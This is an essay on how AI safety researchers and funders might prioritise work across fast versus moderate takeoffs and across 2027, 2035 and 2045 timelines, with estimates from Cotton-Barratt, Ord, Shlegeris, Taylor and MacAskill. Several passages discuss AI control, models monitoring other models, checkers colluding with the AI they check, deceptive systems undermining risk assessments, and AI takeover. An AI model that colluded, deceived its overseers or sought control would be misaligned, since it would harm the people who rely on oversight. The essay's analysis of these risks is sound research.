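| Relevance of today's work, soon compared with later | 5 | 0.5 to 3 | 1.5 |
| Total work by the deadline, later compared with soon | 5 | 1.4 to 30 | 10 |
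| Work already done, later compared with soon | 5 | 1 to 10 | 3 |

With the medians, the direct model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or 3.3, so work on AI soon is worth about three times as much as work on AI later. The growth model gives 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, so work on AI later is worth about 1.5 times as much as work on AI soon. Cotton-Barratt chose assumptions that err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie somewhere between. The growth model probably overvalues work on AI later, since it assumes that the field keeps growing until AI arrives.

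A single changed input can reverse either answer. One respondent thought AI later would receive only 1.4 times as much work as AI soon, which changes the direct model's answer from 3.3 to 0.46 if the other medians stay the same. That model breaks even when the ratio is about three. In the growth model, the respondent who put the ratio of past work at 10 would get 2.2 instead of 0.66. If every input in the direct model took its lowest or highest value at once, the answer would range from 0.12 to 153.

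The mathematical assumptions matter as much as the estimates. Cotton-Barratt cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that found logarithmic returns in mature fields but square-root returns in young ones, measured by the number of leading contributors. AI safety was a young field in 2015. With square-root returns, the marginal effect falls as 1/√*R*, so ten times as much work reduces it by a factor of only 3.2. The direct model then gives 1.04, and the advantage of AI soon disappears.

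Averaging *R* can also mislead. Suppose AI later is equally likely to receive twice as much work as AI soon or 18 times as much. The average is ten, but the marginal effect depends on 1/*R*, which averages about 1/3.6. Using that figure instead of 1/10 lowers the direct model's answer from 3.3 to 1.2. Uncertainty about how much work a scenario will receive raises the expected value of adding to it, because extra work matters most when others do little. Cotton-Barratt mentions this correction, but the published calculation uses the simple medians.

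The probability estimate is now the most outdated input. Toby Ord's middle estimate for transformative AI is now 2038, only three years after the end of the "soon" period, so a ratio near 1 would be more reasonable than 0.22. That change alone would raise the growth model's result from 0.66 to 3. Anyone repeating the exercise would also have to re-estimate the other inputs, because far more people now work on the problem.

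Cotton-Barratt concluded that work on the two problems is of broadly similar value, with a weak case for doing more to prepare for AI arriving soon. Part of that case is that people have little incentive to prepare for an unlikely early arrival. They will probably look foolish afterwards, and few people want to spend twenty years on work that will probably seem wasted. A field that lets people follow their own preferences may therefore neglect unlikely scenarios even when they deserve attention.

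### The S-shaped success curve

Cotton-Barratt's models leave out how likely humanity is to succeed in each scenario. Buck Shlegeris argues in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* that this likelihood should affect which scenarios people work on. Extra work can improve little if safety is almost assured, and probably won't be enough if failure is almost certain.

Models usually represent how the chance of success depends on progress with a logistic curve. As progress increases, the chance of success rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears 100%. Each equal step of progress multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by the same factor.

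*Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applies this to a fictional company building insecure drones that carry cash and trade goods. Good advice might reduce the odds against the project from 1,000,000:1 to 200,000:1. Its chance of success is then five times as high, but still rounds to 0.0%. The same fivefold improvement in the odds would raise a 15% chance to about 47%, and a 99% chance to 99.8%.

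If the chance of success is *p*, a small step of progress raises it in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*). This product falls slowly at first as *p* moves away from 50%, but drops from 0.25 at 50% to 0.0099 at 1% or 99%. The same step therefore does about 25 times as much good at 50% as at 1% or 99%.

| Chance of success | Effect of a small step, compared with 50% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 30% or 70% | 84% |
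| 10% or 90% | 36% |
| 5% or 95% | 19% |
| 1% or 99% | 4% |

Optimists and pessimists should therefore focus on different worlds. An optimist might give an 80% chance to a world where safety is easy and success is 99% likely, and a 20% chance to a harder world where success is 50% likely. Multiplying each world's probability by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of success in that world, gives about 0.008 for the easy world and 0.05 for the hard one. This optimist should work on the hard world, because work aimed at it is about six times as valuable even after accounting for its lower probability.

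A pessimist might give an 80% chance to a world where success is 1% likely and a 20% chance to one where it is 50% likely. By the same arithmetic, the pessimist should work on the better world instead. Shlegeris observes that many prominent safety researchers think catastrophe is substantially less likely than not, and that this is largely why they study scenarios they consider surprisingly bad.

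A pessimist can take this too far. Aiming at better worlds makes sense only if the calculation still includes how unlikely they are. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, an investor wants to assume that every discouraging fact is false, because success would otherwise be impossible. The security expert replies that someone might reasonably do this once in a lifetime, but that such assumptions quickly accumulate. If a plan relies on five independent pieces of luck, each with a 30% chance, the chance of getting all five is about 0.2%.

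### Where the two curves disagree

The two approaches can give opposite advice about a fast takeoff. With logarithmic returns, an extra year of work is worth more in a scenario that will receive little work. On the S-shaped curve, so little work may leave the scenario close to hopeless, so an extra year would do almost nothing.

A reader raised this in a comment on Cotton-Barratt and Ord's essay. The reply accepted that the chance of success should make a difference, but only a modest one, because no argument about the difficulty of AI safety is very robust. It added that if the horizontal axis of the S-curve shows the logarithm of effort, the most valuable work may lie towards the left of the curve rather than in the middle.

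Suppose that doubling the total effort doubles the odds of success, and that 1,000 researcher-years would give a 50% chance. Ten researcher-years would then give about a 1% chance. An extra year would add nearly 0.1 percentage points to the chance of success if ten years were already committed, but only 0.025 if 1,000 were. The extra year is worth about four times as much in the nearly hopeless case because it increases total effort by 10%, compared with 0.1% in the other case.

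The answer reverses if the curve is steeper. If each doubling of effort multiplies the odds of success by eight, an extra year does over five times as much good at a 50% chance of success as at 1%. Assuming such a steep curve requires a good idea of how hard the problem is, because success then goes from unlikely to likely within a narrow range of effort. The less certain people are about the difficulty, the less likely their own effort is to determine whether the problem gets solved, as Fin Moorhouse (2024) argues in *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*.

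The gentler curve is easier to defend for AI safety. But it still implies a 52% chance that the difficulty lies within a single tenfold range, well above the 30% in the Global Priorities Project's test. Someone who has no idea how difficult the problem is should use an even flatter curve, and the middle of a very flat S-curve is almost the straight line that the logarithmic model assumes.

The *p*(1 − *p*) rule works best for comparing worlds that will receive the same amount of work but differ in difficulty. If the amount of work, *R*, also differs and the curves are equally steep, the marginal effect is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*)/*R*. Suppose a fast takeoff will receive a tenth as much work as a moderate one, where success is 50% likely. If success in the fast takeoff is 5% likely, an extra year of work on it is worth about 1.9 times as much as a year on the moderate one, before allowing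 for how likely each takeoff is. If success is only 1% likely, the extra year is worth about 0.4 times as much. The two are equal at about 2.6%, so work on a neglected scenario can be worth more even when success there is unlikely, but not when it is extremely unlikely.

### What if the probabilities are only guesses?

These comparisons rely on numbers that nobody can measure. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject cost-benefit analysis based on estimates of catastrophic AI risk. An insurer can predict car accidents from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate odds from the rules. AI catastrophe has no comparable past cases and no precise model, so forecasters rely on personal judgement, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

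Their earlier essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, illustrates this with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which few participants changed their minds. A quarter of the AI experts put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more. The forecasting specialists' median estimate was 0.38%, and a quarter of them gave estimates too close to zero to see on the published graph.

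Track records can't settle which forecaster is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives an answer below 1%. That forecaster will greatly exaggerate the risk of very rare disasters, yet with a standard scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to tell reliably which of the two was better.

This is a strong objection to using a figure such as "3% risk of extinction" to justify restricting what people may build. It is a weaker objection to comparing scenarios, because the formula uses ratios. If a forecaster exaggerates the danger tenfold in both a fast and a moderate takeoff, the error cancels. Narayanan and Kapoor also limit their objection to public policy and accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers. A researcher has to choose some project and does not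 need to justify the choice to every citizen. The Global Priorities Project points out that people who set priorities without estimates still make implicit judgements about what is worthwhile.

But not every error cancels, because someone may exaggerate the risk of a fast takeoff while judging the risk of a moderate one correctly. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that nobody can be sure whether some policies would reduce the risk or increase it. If a project might do harm, knowing that its scenario is neglected doesn't help, because neglect makes the harm larger too. This is a greater problem for restrictions on AI than for most safety research. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if their main assumptions are wrong. One reader replied that the same uncertainty should make them less confident that restricting AI would increase the risk.

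Even rough estimates can limit how much the scenarios differ in probability, and probably in difficulty. If a fast takeoff, a moderate one and a plateau each have at least a 10% chance, none can be more than eight times as likely as another. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* argues that if returns are logarithmic, the expected share of a problem solved by doubling the effort on it rarely differs by more than a factor of 100 between plausible problems. Two takeoff scenarios pose much the same technical problem, so the benefit of doubling effort should differ far less between them. The amount of work each scenario will receive has no such limit and could differ by a factor of several hundred.

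The larger the likely errors in an estimate, the larger an advantage has to be before it is worth acting on. If each of three ratios could easily be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and the errors are unrelated, their product could easily be wrong by a factor of about seven. Cotton-Barratt's 3.3 and 0.66 are both within a factor of seven of 1, so neither is enough to tell which problem deserved more work in 2015. Errors of this size would be much less likely to account for a fiftyfold advantage.

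When the estimates are this close, researchers should usually choose based on the quality of the projects available to them. Cotton-Barratt concluded that an unusually good opportunity in one scenario is often better than a typical one in the other. A researcher who would be ten times as productive on a problem specific to moderate takeoffs should work on it, even if work on fast takeoffs appears three times as valuable.

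## Should safety research today aim at a fast takeoff?

Cotton-Barratt and Ord argue that technical safety research should aim mainly at a fast takeoff, even though they think a slower one would probably end better. A fast takeoff would leave people little time to work on safety once they could see the danger, so earlier research would make up most of all the safety research done. In a slower takeoff, the same research would be a small part of a much larger effort.

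### Why a slower takeoff would receive more work

Safety researchers don't yet know what form the most dangerous AI will take, so some of their current work will turn out to be useless. In a slower takeoff, they would spend years working with systems close to the dangerous ones and could choose their projects accordingly. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think this could make the researchers' work several times more valuable.

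People would also do far more safety work. If powerful AI were visibly close, public support for this work might match or exceed support for work on climate change, and the total might reach hundreds of times what people had done before. Adding people can't speed up some research, because one result has to come before the next. But according to the essay, the extra people would probably matter more than this limit, and a slower takeoff would also leave more time for step-by-step work.

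A slower takeoff would also give rival companies time to catch up, so no single AI would be far ahead of the rest. This would reduce the risk from one system that behaved well until it was strong enough to turn on its makers. But Cotton-Barratt and Ord are unsure whether having many competing AIs would be better overall.

Far less safety work could get done during a fast takeoff than during a moderate one. Suppose people have done 1,000 researcher-years of safety work when takeoff begins, and that a fast takeoff leaves time for 100 more while a moderate one leaves time for 200,000 (invented numbers). With the logarithmic returns described earlier, an extra researcher-year before takeoff is worth about 180 times as much if takeoff is fast. No published forecast makes a fast takeoff close to 180 times less likely than a moderate one.

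This advantage shrinks as the field grows. If people did 20,000 researcher-years of work before takeoff and the later amounts stayed the same, an extra researcher-year would be worth only about 11 times as much in the fast takeoff. The calculation also leaves out research by AI. In a fast takeoff, AI systems might do more safety research in a month than people had done in years, provided people could trust the results.

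### Research and strategy

The essay concludes that technical researchers may reasonably work as if takeoff will be fast, because their early work matters most in that case. But it argues that people choosing a strategy should not assume a fast takeoff, because their choices may affect how likely it is, and that they should try to make takeoff slower if they can.

Safety researchers study recursive self-improvement because it could produce a fast takeoff, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord think that makes sense. But telling the world how powerful a self-improving AI would be might encourage people to build one. In July 2026 David Krueger, a reviewer for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), described AI companies as racing towards recursive self-improvement. Nobody can say how much such warnings contributed, since the companies also had obvious commercial reasons to race.

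The essay's other example is neuromorphic AI, which imitates the structure of the brain. It would probably be harder to understand and control than AI with a clear internal design, so it would make a fast takeoff more dangerous. But an AI that is hard to understand may also be bad at improving itself, which would make a fast takeoff less likely. The example below, again with invented numbers, shows how that could work out.

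| | Clear design | Brain-like design |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a fast takeoff | 50% | 20% |
| Risk of catastrophe in a fast takeoff | 30% | 40% |
| Risk of catastrophe in a moderate takeoff | 8% | 10% |
| Overall risk | 19% | 16% |

The brain-like design is more dangerous than the alternative in either kind of takeoff, but it is safer overall. A planner who assumed a fast takeoff would compare only 30% with 40% and choose the alternative, which is more dangerous overall.

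Some technical research also affects takeoff speed. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) point out in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* that training AI on human feedback began as a safety technique and also made chatbots much more useful. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, could speed up AI research in general. People running such projects have to consider how their work affects the odds of a fast takeoff, just as a government would.

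### Does early work stay relevant?

Early safety research has a mixed record. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute was once a leading supporter of agent foundations, which tries to define ideas such as agency and optimisation exactly. According to Delaney and colleagues, it moved away from this work because it had grown pessimistic about getting significant results in time. Training on human feedback, by contrast, was introduced in 2017 and was still central to AI companies' safety research years later. Researchers could try it on the AI systems of the day and improve it as those systems changed.

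How useful today's safety research would be in a fast takeoff depends on when the takeoff starts. If it starts within two years, the first systems involved will probably resemble current ones, so research on current models should apply to them, but it may not apply to the systems they build a few months later. If the takeoff is twenty years away, even the first systems may be unfamiliar, though researchers will have had most of that time to learn about them.

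So early safety work is most likely to help if it focuses on the start of a fast takeoff, when AI first does most AI research. If people can trust the systems doing that research, they can use them to make the next ones safe. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak rejects the view that AI is already aligned well enough to take over this work. Barak expects progress to need many rounds of experiments, in which AI can assist but "will not be a magic bullet". A fast takeoff would leave little time for those experiments.

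### Would extra work make any difference?

A fast takeoff could be so hard to survive that extra work barely helps. But in the earlier example, a scenario with a tenth as much work remained the better target unless its chance of success fell below about 2.6%, and few people can claim to know that the chance is that low.

That arithmetic counts all researcher-years equally, but some work takes years however many people do it. If a safety method takes five years of experiments, each building on the last, then doubling the number of researchers during a three-month takeoff achieves almost nothing. Starting five years earlier could mean the method is ready in time. A moderate takeoff that lasts four years is also too short for those experiments, so this work is urgent in both scenarios, and the researchers who join later can't make up for a late start. Every organisation able to build dangerous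 AI must also learn and use the method, and new scientific ideas can take decades to win general acceptance.

A fast takeoff might also attract more concern than Cotton-Barratt and Ord expect. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* compares it to switching on a particle collider or testing the first atomic bomb, where the feared disaster would have come suddenly at a clear threshold, unlike the gradual harm from climate change. The post suggests, based on what it acknowledges are very few examples, that people would probably stop a project that clearly posed such a risk if the arguments behind the fear were understandable.

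Recent events make that guess look optimistic. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if danger approached. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have endorsed a possible pause, but only if companies in several countries stop at the same time on terms that others can verify. AI research also has no single moment like pressing a detonator, so people might not agree that they had reached the threshold until after they had passed it.

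### How takeoff speed changes the researcher's job

In 2022 Buck Shlegeris argued that takeoff speed changes what safety researchers should do. If takeoff is fast, the danger never looks much more obvious than it does now, and the people already worried about it have to do most of the research. They can work directly on solving the problem, as ordinary scientists do.

In a slower takeoff, companies run into early versions of the problem in their own products and assign many people to it. Researchers who worry about catastrophe then work alongside a larger group that may be less cautious or less inclined to plan ahead, so they have to predict what that group will do unprompted and work on what it will miss. Shlegeris thought many disagreements about research projects came from people unknowingly assuming different takeoff speeds.

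Several proposals aim to help people judge AI work that they can't check for themselves, such as a program too long for anyone to read. One is to have another AI point out the flaws. Another is debate, in which two AIs criticise each other's reasoning and a person decides which one is right. A third, called iterated distillation and amplification, starts with a person who has many copies of a trusted AI as assistants. Developers train a new AI to imitate the whole team, then give the person copies of the new AI and repeat the process.

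In a fast takeoff, these methods will be ready only if concerned researchers develop them in advance. In a slower one, people will already be using AI to answer many kinds of questions, and they will very likely also ask it to check the next AI. Shlegeris therefore came to see such proposals largely as forecasts of what industry would do anyway. On this view, researchers add most by finding out where the simple versions fail. A checker may share the blind spots of the AI it checks, it may be too weak to follow that AI's reasoning, or the two may cooperate against the person.

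Companies have since done much of what Shlegeris predicted. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI uses one of its strongest reasoning models to monitor the coding agents its staff use. The monitor reads the agents' full conversations, including their reasoning, and alerts the company to suspicious actions. Barak calls the ability to monitor models with other models perhaps the best news in AI safety so far. It works because models have shown little sign of scheming or colluding. Barak warned in March 2026 that if this changed, even measuring their alignment would be hard.

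Critics of Shlegeris's account reply that a slower takeoff may teach companies the wrong lessons. Customers complain about faults they can see, so companies fix those and leave the rest. A social media company, for instance, will change a feed that annoys people, but users may be happy with one that shows them only opinions they share. Training on human approval could make this worse by rewarding answers that merely look right. A company could also fix a thousand separate faults in a self-driving car without learning anything that would help with a superintelligence.

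If the critics are right, companies could do a lot of safety work and still miss the most dangerous problems. That gives outside researchers a reason to look for hidden failures even in a slow takeoff, but not to repeat work that companies already do for their customers.

### Can anyone predict what industry will neglect?

In 2024, Delaney and colleagues collected 80 safety papers that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published since January 2022, sorted them by topic, and asked whether reputation, regulation or better products would lead companies to do more on each topic. Better use of human feedback accounted for 39% of the papers and interpretability for 24%. They expected companies to prefer human feedback methods that already worked over speculative ones such as debate.

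They expected three topics to stay neglected:

- model organisms, which are AI systems that researchers deliberately give a dangerous trait so that they can study it, because the results could embarrass a company or expose it to lawsuits
- multi-agent safety, which deals with harm from interactions between AI systems, because it is hard to say whose system is to blame
- safety by design, which looks for fundamentally safer ways to build AI, because it could mean abandoning methods that make money

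They found no company papers on control, which means preventing an AI from doing harm even if it tries to. But they thought companies would start working on it if outsiders showed it was promising.

The forecast for control was accurate. By 2026 OpenAI was monitoring its own agents, and both it and Anthropic were mentoring outside researchers on control. The forecast for model organisms was less accurate, because both companies were mentoring researchers on those too, although Delaney and colleagues had said that Anthropic might be an exception. Multi-agent safety still looks like a gap, and Barak lists supervising vast numbers of agents among the problems alignment research has not yet covered properly. Someone who had planned a ten-year career around model organisms because they expected companies to ignore the topic would have had to reconsider within two years.

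### Who does safety work now?

Safety research has grown quickly, and much of the growth has come from outside the groups that first worried about AI takeover. At the three main machine-learning conferences, the number of accepted papers on AI safety rose from 9 in 2019 to 999 in 2026, with one of that year's conferences still to come. Their share of all accepted papers rose from 0.3% to 8.3%. A language model classified the papers from their titles and abstracts, so the numbers depend on a loose definition of safety.

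In 2019, five of the nine papers had an identifiable link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers with available text had one, though the search will have missed some links. By rough estimates, the number of people working full time on technical AI safety grew only from 300 to 600 between 2022 and 2025. Both trends fit Shlegeris's description of a slower takeoff, in which people who don't particularly fear catastrophe take up safety research.

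Companies' own output on extreme risks has grown much less. The Future of Life Institute counted the following papers, using a narrower definition of safety.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Alibaba | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
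| Total | 22 | 40 | 41 | 24 |

Published papers are a poor guide to how much effort a company puts into safety. Lennart Finke, in *How much of AI labs research is safety*, found that the safety share of Anthropic's posts had fallen steeply while OpenAI's had risen. Readers replied that the count had missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog, and that companies publish very little of their work on making their best models more capable. Outsiders don't know how much of that unpublished work there is, so they can't calculate what fraction of a company's research is about safety.

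Governments do more on AI safety than they did a few years ago. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that more countries now have state AI safety institutes, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a section on assessing the risk of losing control of AI. Britain's institute has more than 100 technical staff. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, a fund it backs with other governments, companies and charities awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round. A similar programme was unlikely in 2026.

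These are small sums for the industry. The largest cloud companies were on track to raise several thousand times as much as that round of grants by selling bonds in 2026. In the UK government's announcement of the fund, the institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, called alignment one of the most "under-resourced challenges of our time". More money may be coming, because OpenAI's foundation has promised to invest at least $1 billion within a year, partly in protecting society against AI risks and partly in health.

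### What companies still neglect

Some neglected problems matter most if AI spreads through society over many years. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability by five companies and six American universities, published up to March 2025. Company research increasingly concentrated on training and testing models before release. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with high-stakes problems that arise when models are in use, such as persuasion, misinformation, and mistakes in medicine or finance. The university share was low partly because outsiders can't see how people use the models.

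Much of a fast takeoff could happen before any release, so testing models just before release could come too late. A company might use its strongest model for months to build the next one while the public still had an older version. The Future of Life Institute found no public plan for monitoring internal use at xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba or Mistral, although Z.ai described some safeguards in its survey response. The institute also advised OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before most staff get a model.

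Anthropic has promised to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for problems. It acknowledges in its policy that AI will do much of the research behind its risk assessments, so a deceptive system could undermine them. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave six of the nine companies they graded an F for their plans to prevent the worst outcomes, and none scored above a D+. The reviewers shared a grading scale but each decided how to weigh the evidence, so the grades partly reflect their judgement. But the institute also found no public strategy for preventing such outcomes at DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral.

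Researchers who want to prepare for a fast takeoff therefore still have neglected work to do, especially on how to supervise AI that does AI research. That work would also be useful in a moderate takeoff, since AI would take over the research there too. Projects that would help only if takeoff lasted a few weeks are harder to justify.

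## Does preventing a takeover count for as much in every scenario?

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain lasting control over humanity against its will. A world that avoids this could still fall under the rule of a few people, suffer a ruinous war or commit itself too early to bad values. If these outcomes are more likely in one scenario than another, preventing a takeover does less good there, however few people are working on it. The comparisons so far have left out this difference by treating every prevented catastrophe as equally valuable.

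Mia Taylor and the philosopher Will MacAskill estimate the size of this effect in the January 2026 note from Forethought. They compare dates for the full automation of AI research rather than takeoff speeds.

### Takeover impact and trajectory impact

Taylor and MacAskill distinguish two ways to improve the long-run future. Takeover impact comes from making an AI takeover less likely, and equals the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of the future if no takeover happens. Trajectory impact comes from improving that future, for example by preventing coups that rely on AI, and equals the improvement multiplied by the chance of avoiding takeover.

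They measure value on a scale where 0 is the future after an AI takeover and 1 is the best achievable future. Suppose the chance of avoiding takeover is 80% and a future without takeover would be worth 0.20. A project that raises the chance to 81% adds 0.01 × 0.20, or 0.002. A project that raises the value of that future to 0.21 adds 0.80 × 0.01, or 0.008.

A project may raise both the chance of avoiding takeover, from *P* to *P′*, and the value of the future, from *K* to *K′*. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, the newsletter version of the note, gives the general formula for the value the project adds, (*P′* − *P*)*K* + *P′*(*K′* − *K*).

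MacAskill thinks there is far more room to improve the future's trajectory than the chance of survival. In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), he puts the chance of surviving this century above 80%, but expects the future to be less than 10% as good as it could be. If those figures are exactly 80% and 10%, and the best possible future is worth 1, removing all risk to survival would add 0.02 in expected value, while making the surviving futures as good as possible would add 0.72. Raising their value from 10% to just 12.5% would do as much good as removing the risk. But improving the future is probably harder than improving the chance of survival, and MacAskill considers this the strongest argument against ranking work on the future's trajectory higher.

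### The three dates

In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies is very likely the first to automate AI research. Software improvements then raise capabilities so quickly that one company or government may gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that nobody else can resist it. Governments and most industries have barely adopted AI, and no binding international agreement exists. People who care about AI safety have plenty of money from investments in AI companies, but no time to spend most of it well.

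In the 2035 scenario, AI at least as capable as the models of early 2026 has had a decade to spread through the economy. The United States probably still leads, perhaps through a different company or a government project. In the 2045 scenario, China is about as likely to lead as the United States, and takeoff is probably slower than in either earlier scenario.

If superintelligence arrives later, institutions will have more time to prepare. But authoritarian governments will also have more influence, and there will be more years in which people could use AI to make weapons before anyone has superintelligence to help with defence.

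### How the estimate works

Taylor and MacAskill assume that almost all the expected value lies in the chance of reaching a near-best future. They split this chance into four conditions, each of which assumes that the ones above it hold:

- no group of fewer than 20 people gains control of nearly all the world's resources
- no war, pandemic or other catastrophe causes extinction or lasting damage to civilisation
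- enough people with power have values that would lead them to a near-best future if they reflected carefully
- society does not fix its values too early, fall for corrupting ideas or fail to strike bargains between groups that want different things

| Chance of | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | Taylor, 2045 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 | MacAskill, 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
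| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Good-enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Sound reflection and bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Published result | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Taylor's figures for 2027 multiply to 0.21 (0.76 × 0.97 × 0.57 × 0.50). The figures for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not the published 0.14, but this doesn't change the order.

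The 2035 result is 1.29 times the 2027 result for Taylor and 1.54 times for MacAskill. Cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario therefore does as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 points (Taylor) or 1.5 points (MacAskill) in the 2027 scenario. This comparison leaves out how likely each scenario is, which people have to weigh separately.

MacAskill's results are much lower than Taylor's because he thinks few people have good enough values. This difference has little effect on comparisons between dates, which depend only on the ratios, but it matters a lot when choosing between takeover work and trajectory work, because preventing a takeover achieves less if the future without one is worth less.

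### Who should aim at which date?

Taylor and MacAskill think researchers and policymakers who already know the field well and can start direct work now should focus on the 2027 scenario. These people could plausibly reduce the risk by 30–50% more in that scenario than in the 2035 one, because few others would have time to learn the job.

Funders should focus on scenarios closer to 2035, because in the 2027 scenario they would run out of skilled people before they ran out of money. With more time, they could build organisations and train researchers. In a slower takeoff, they might also pay for human-level AI researchers, which they could use in almost any number without a drop in skill.

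Money can also grow in the meantime. The note puts the past growth of the effective altruism movement, which supports much of this work, at 10–25% a year. At those rates, its resources would grow two- to sixfold over eight years. But other people's efforts would grow too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a funder's money triples by 2035 while the total work on takeover risk grows fivefold. With logarithmic returns, the money would reduce risk only 60% as much as it would have in 2027. The higher value of the 2035 future raises this to 77% or 92%, so the funder would still need better projects to make up the difference. Savings can also disappear. Of the $46 billion that donors had committed to the movement by 2021, $16.5 billion came from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed the following year.

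The note tentatively recommends that people trying to improve the future beyond survival focus on 2045. A takeover is probably less likely then, partly because a slower takeoff makes it easier to use weaker, trusted AI systems to supervise stronger ones. This makes any improvement to the future more likely to matter. The main doubt is that today's AI learns from human writing and so understands human values well, whereas AI built by some later method might not.

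This advantage may be small. If the chance of avoiding takeover is already 80% in the 2027 scenario, it can rise by at most a quarter, to 100%, at any later date. Taylor and MacAskill also can't tell whether the future would be easier to improve in 2045. People would understand the problems better, but the safety community would probably have lost much of the influence it now has inside leading companies.

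Some trajectory work can also achieve more in early scenarios. Taylor puts the risk of a coup in a dominant United States at 22% in 2027, 10% in 2035 and 7% in 2045. Multiplying these figures by the chance of American dominance gives 19%, 5.5% and 2.5%. Work to prevent such a coup therefore has over seven times as much risk to reduce in the 2027 scenario as in the 2045 one. The advice to aim for later scenarios suits slower work, such as improving how societies reflect on their values.

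Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, tentatively favours planning around the date by which AI has a 30% chance of having arrived. One reason is that people can switch from a short plan to a longer one more easily than the reverse. Another is that, for anyone who considers catastrophe unlikely, most of the remaining danger may come from AI arriving unusually early. A reason to plan for later dates is that many people in the field are still junior and will have more influence then. Delaney also thinks people should specialise even if they agree about the odds, with staff at leading AI companies preparing for very short timelines and high-school students for longer ones.

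### Why 2035 comes out ahead of 2027

Taylor and MacAskill initially expected longer timelines to lead to better futures. They now consider the question open, and write that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked the 2027 scenario first.

The order is so fragile because it depends largely on the factors with the least evidence. The first two conditions make the 2035 future only 4% better than the 2027 one by Taylor's estimates and 6% better by MacAskill's. The rest of the difference comes from values and reflection. Taylor calls these numbers "illegible guesses", and MacAskill is particularly unsure about reflection.

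The assumption that only a near-best future has much value matters even more. Suppose a world that avoids takeover but misses a near-best future is still half as good as the best one. Taylor's results would then be 0.61 for 2027 and 0.64 for 2035, and MacAskill's would be 0.52 and 0.53. Work aimed at 2027 would need to cut risk by only 5% more (Taylor) or 2% more (MacAskill) to do as much good as work aimed at 2035. People who would be content with a decent future can therefore almost ignore this correction.

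Assigning zero value to a future under AI control has the opposite effect. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025) suggests that advanced AI systems may live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would. If a future under AI control were worth 0.02, then on MacAskill's figures preventing a takeover would gain 0.024 in 2027 and 0.048 in 2035, and the required advantage would rise from 54% to 100%. If that future were worth more than 0.044, preventing a takeover in 2027 would make the future worse on average. Because these values are so close to zero, a small change in an assumption can overturn the conclusion.

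The results are also averages over all futures without takeover, but extra safety work matters only in worlds where a takeover would otherwise have happened. Forethought points out in the introduction to its series on better futures that these worlds are more likely to be badly coordinated. Their futures are therefore probably worse than average, even if takeover is prevented. This might reduce the value of preventing takeover most in the 2045 scenario, because more of the well-run worlds would avoid takeover without extra help.

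### How much depends on China?

The 2045 future does badly in both estimates mainly because China is more likely to lead. Taylor gives China a 10% chance of a decisive strategic advantage in 2027, 30% in 2035 and 50% in 2045, and thinks half of these cases would end with a tiny group in control. For 2035, that is a 15% risk, compared with 5.5% from a coup in a dominant United States. Subtracting both from 100% leaves 79.5%, which the table rounds to 80%.

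If Chinese dominance were instead no riskier than American dominance, Taylor's result would rise to 0.31 for 2035 and 0.20 for 2045. If China's role were also the only reason that values and reflection get worse after 2035, which is a stronger claim than Taylor makes, the result for 2045 would be 0.32, slightly higher than for 2035. The 2035 future would also be 44% better than the 2027 one, instead of about 30%. People who worry less about China than Taylor does should therefore put more weight on later dates.

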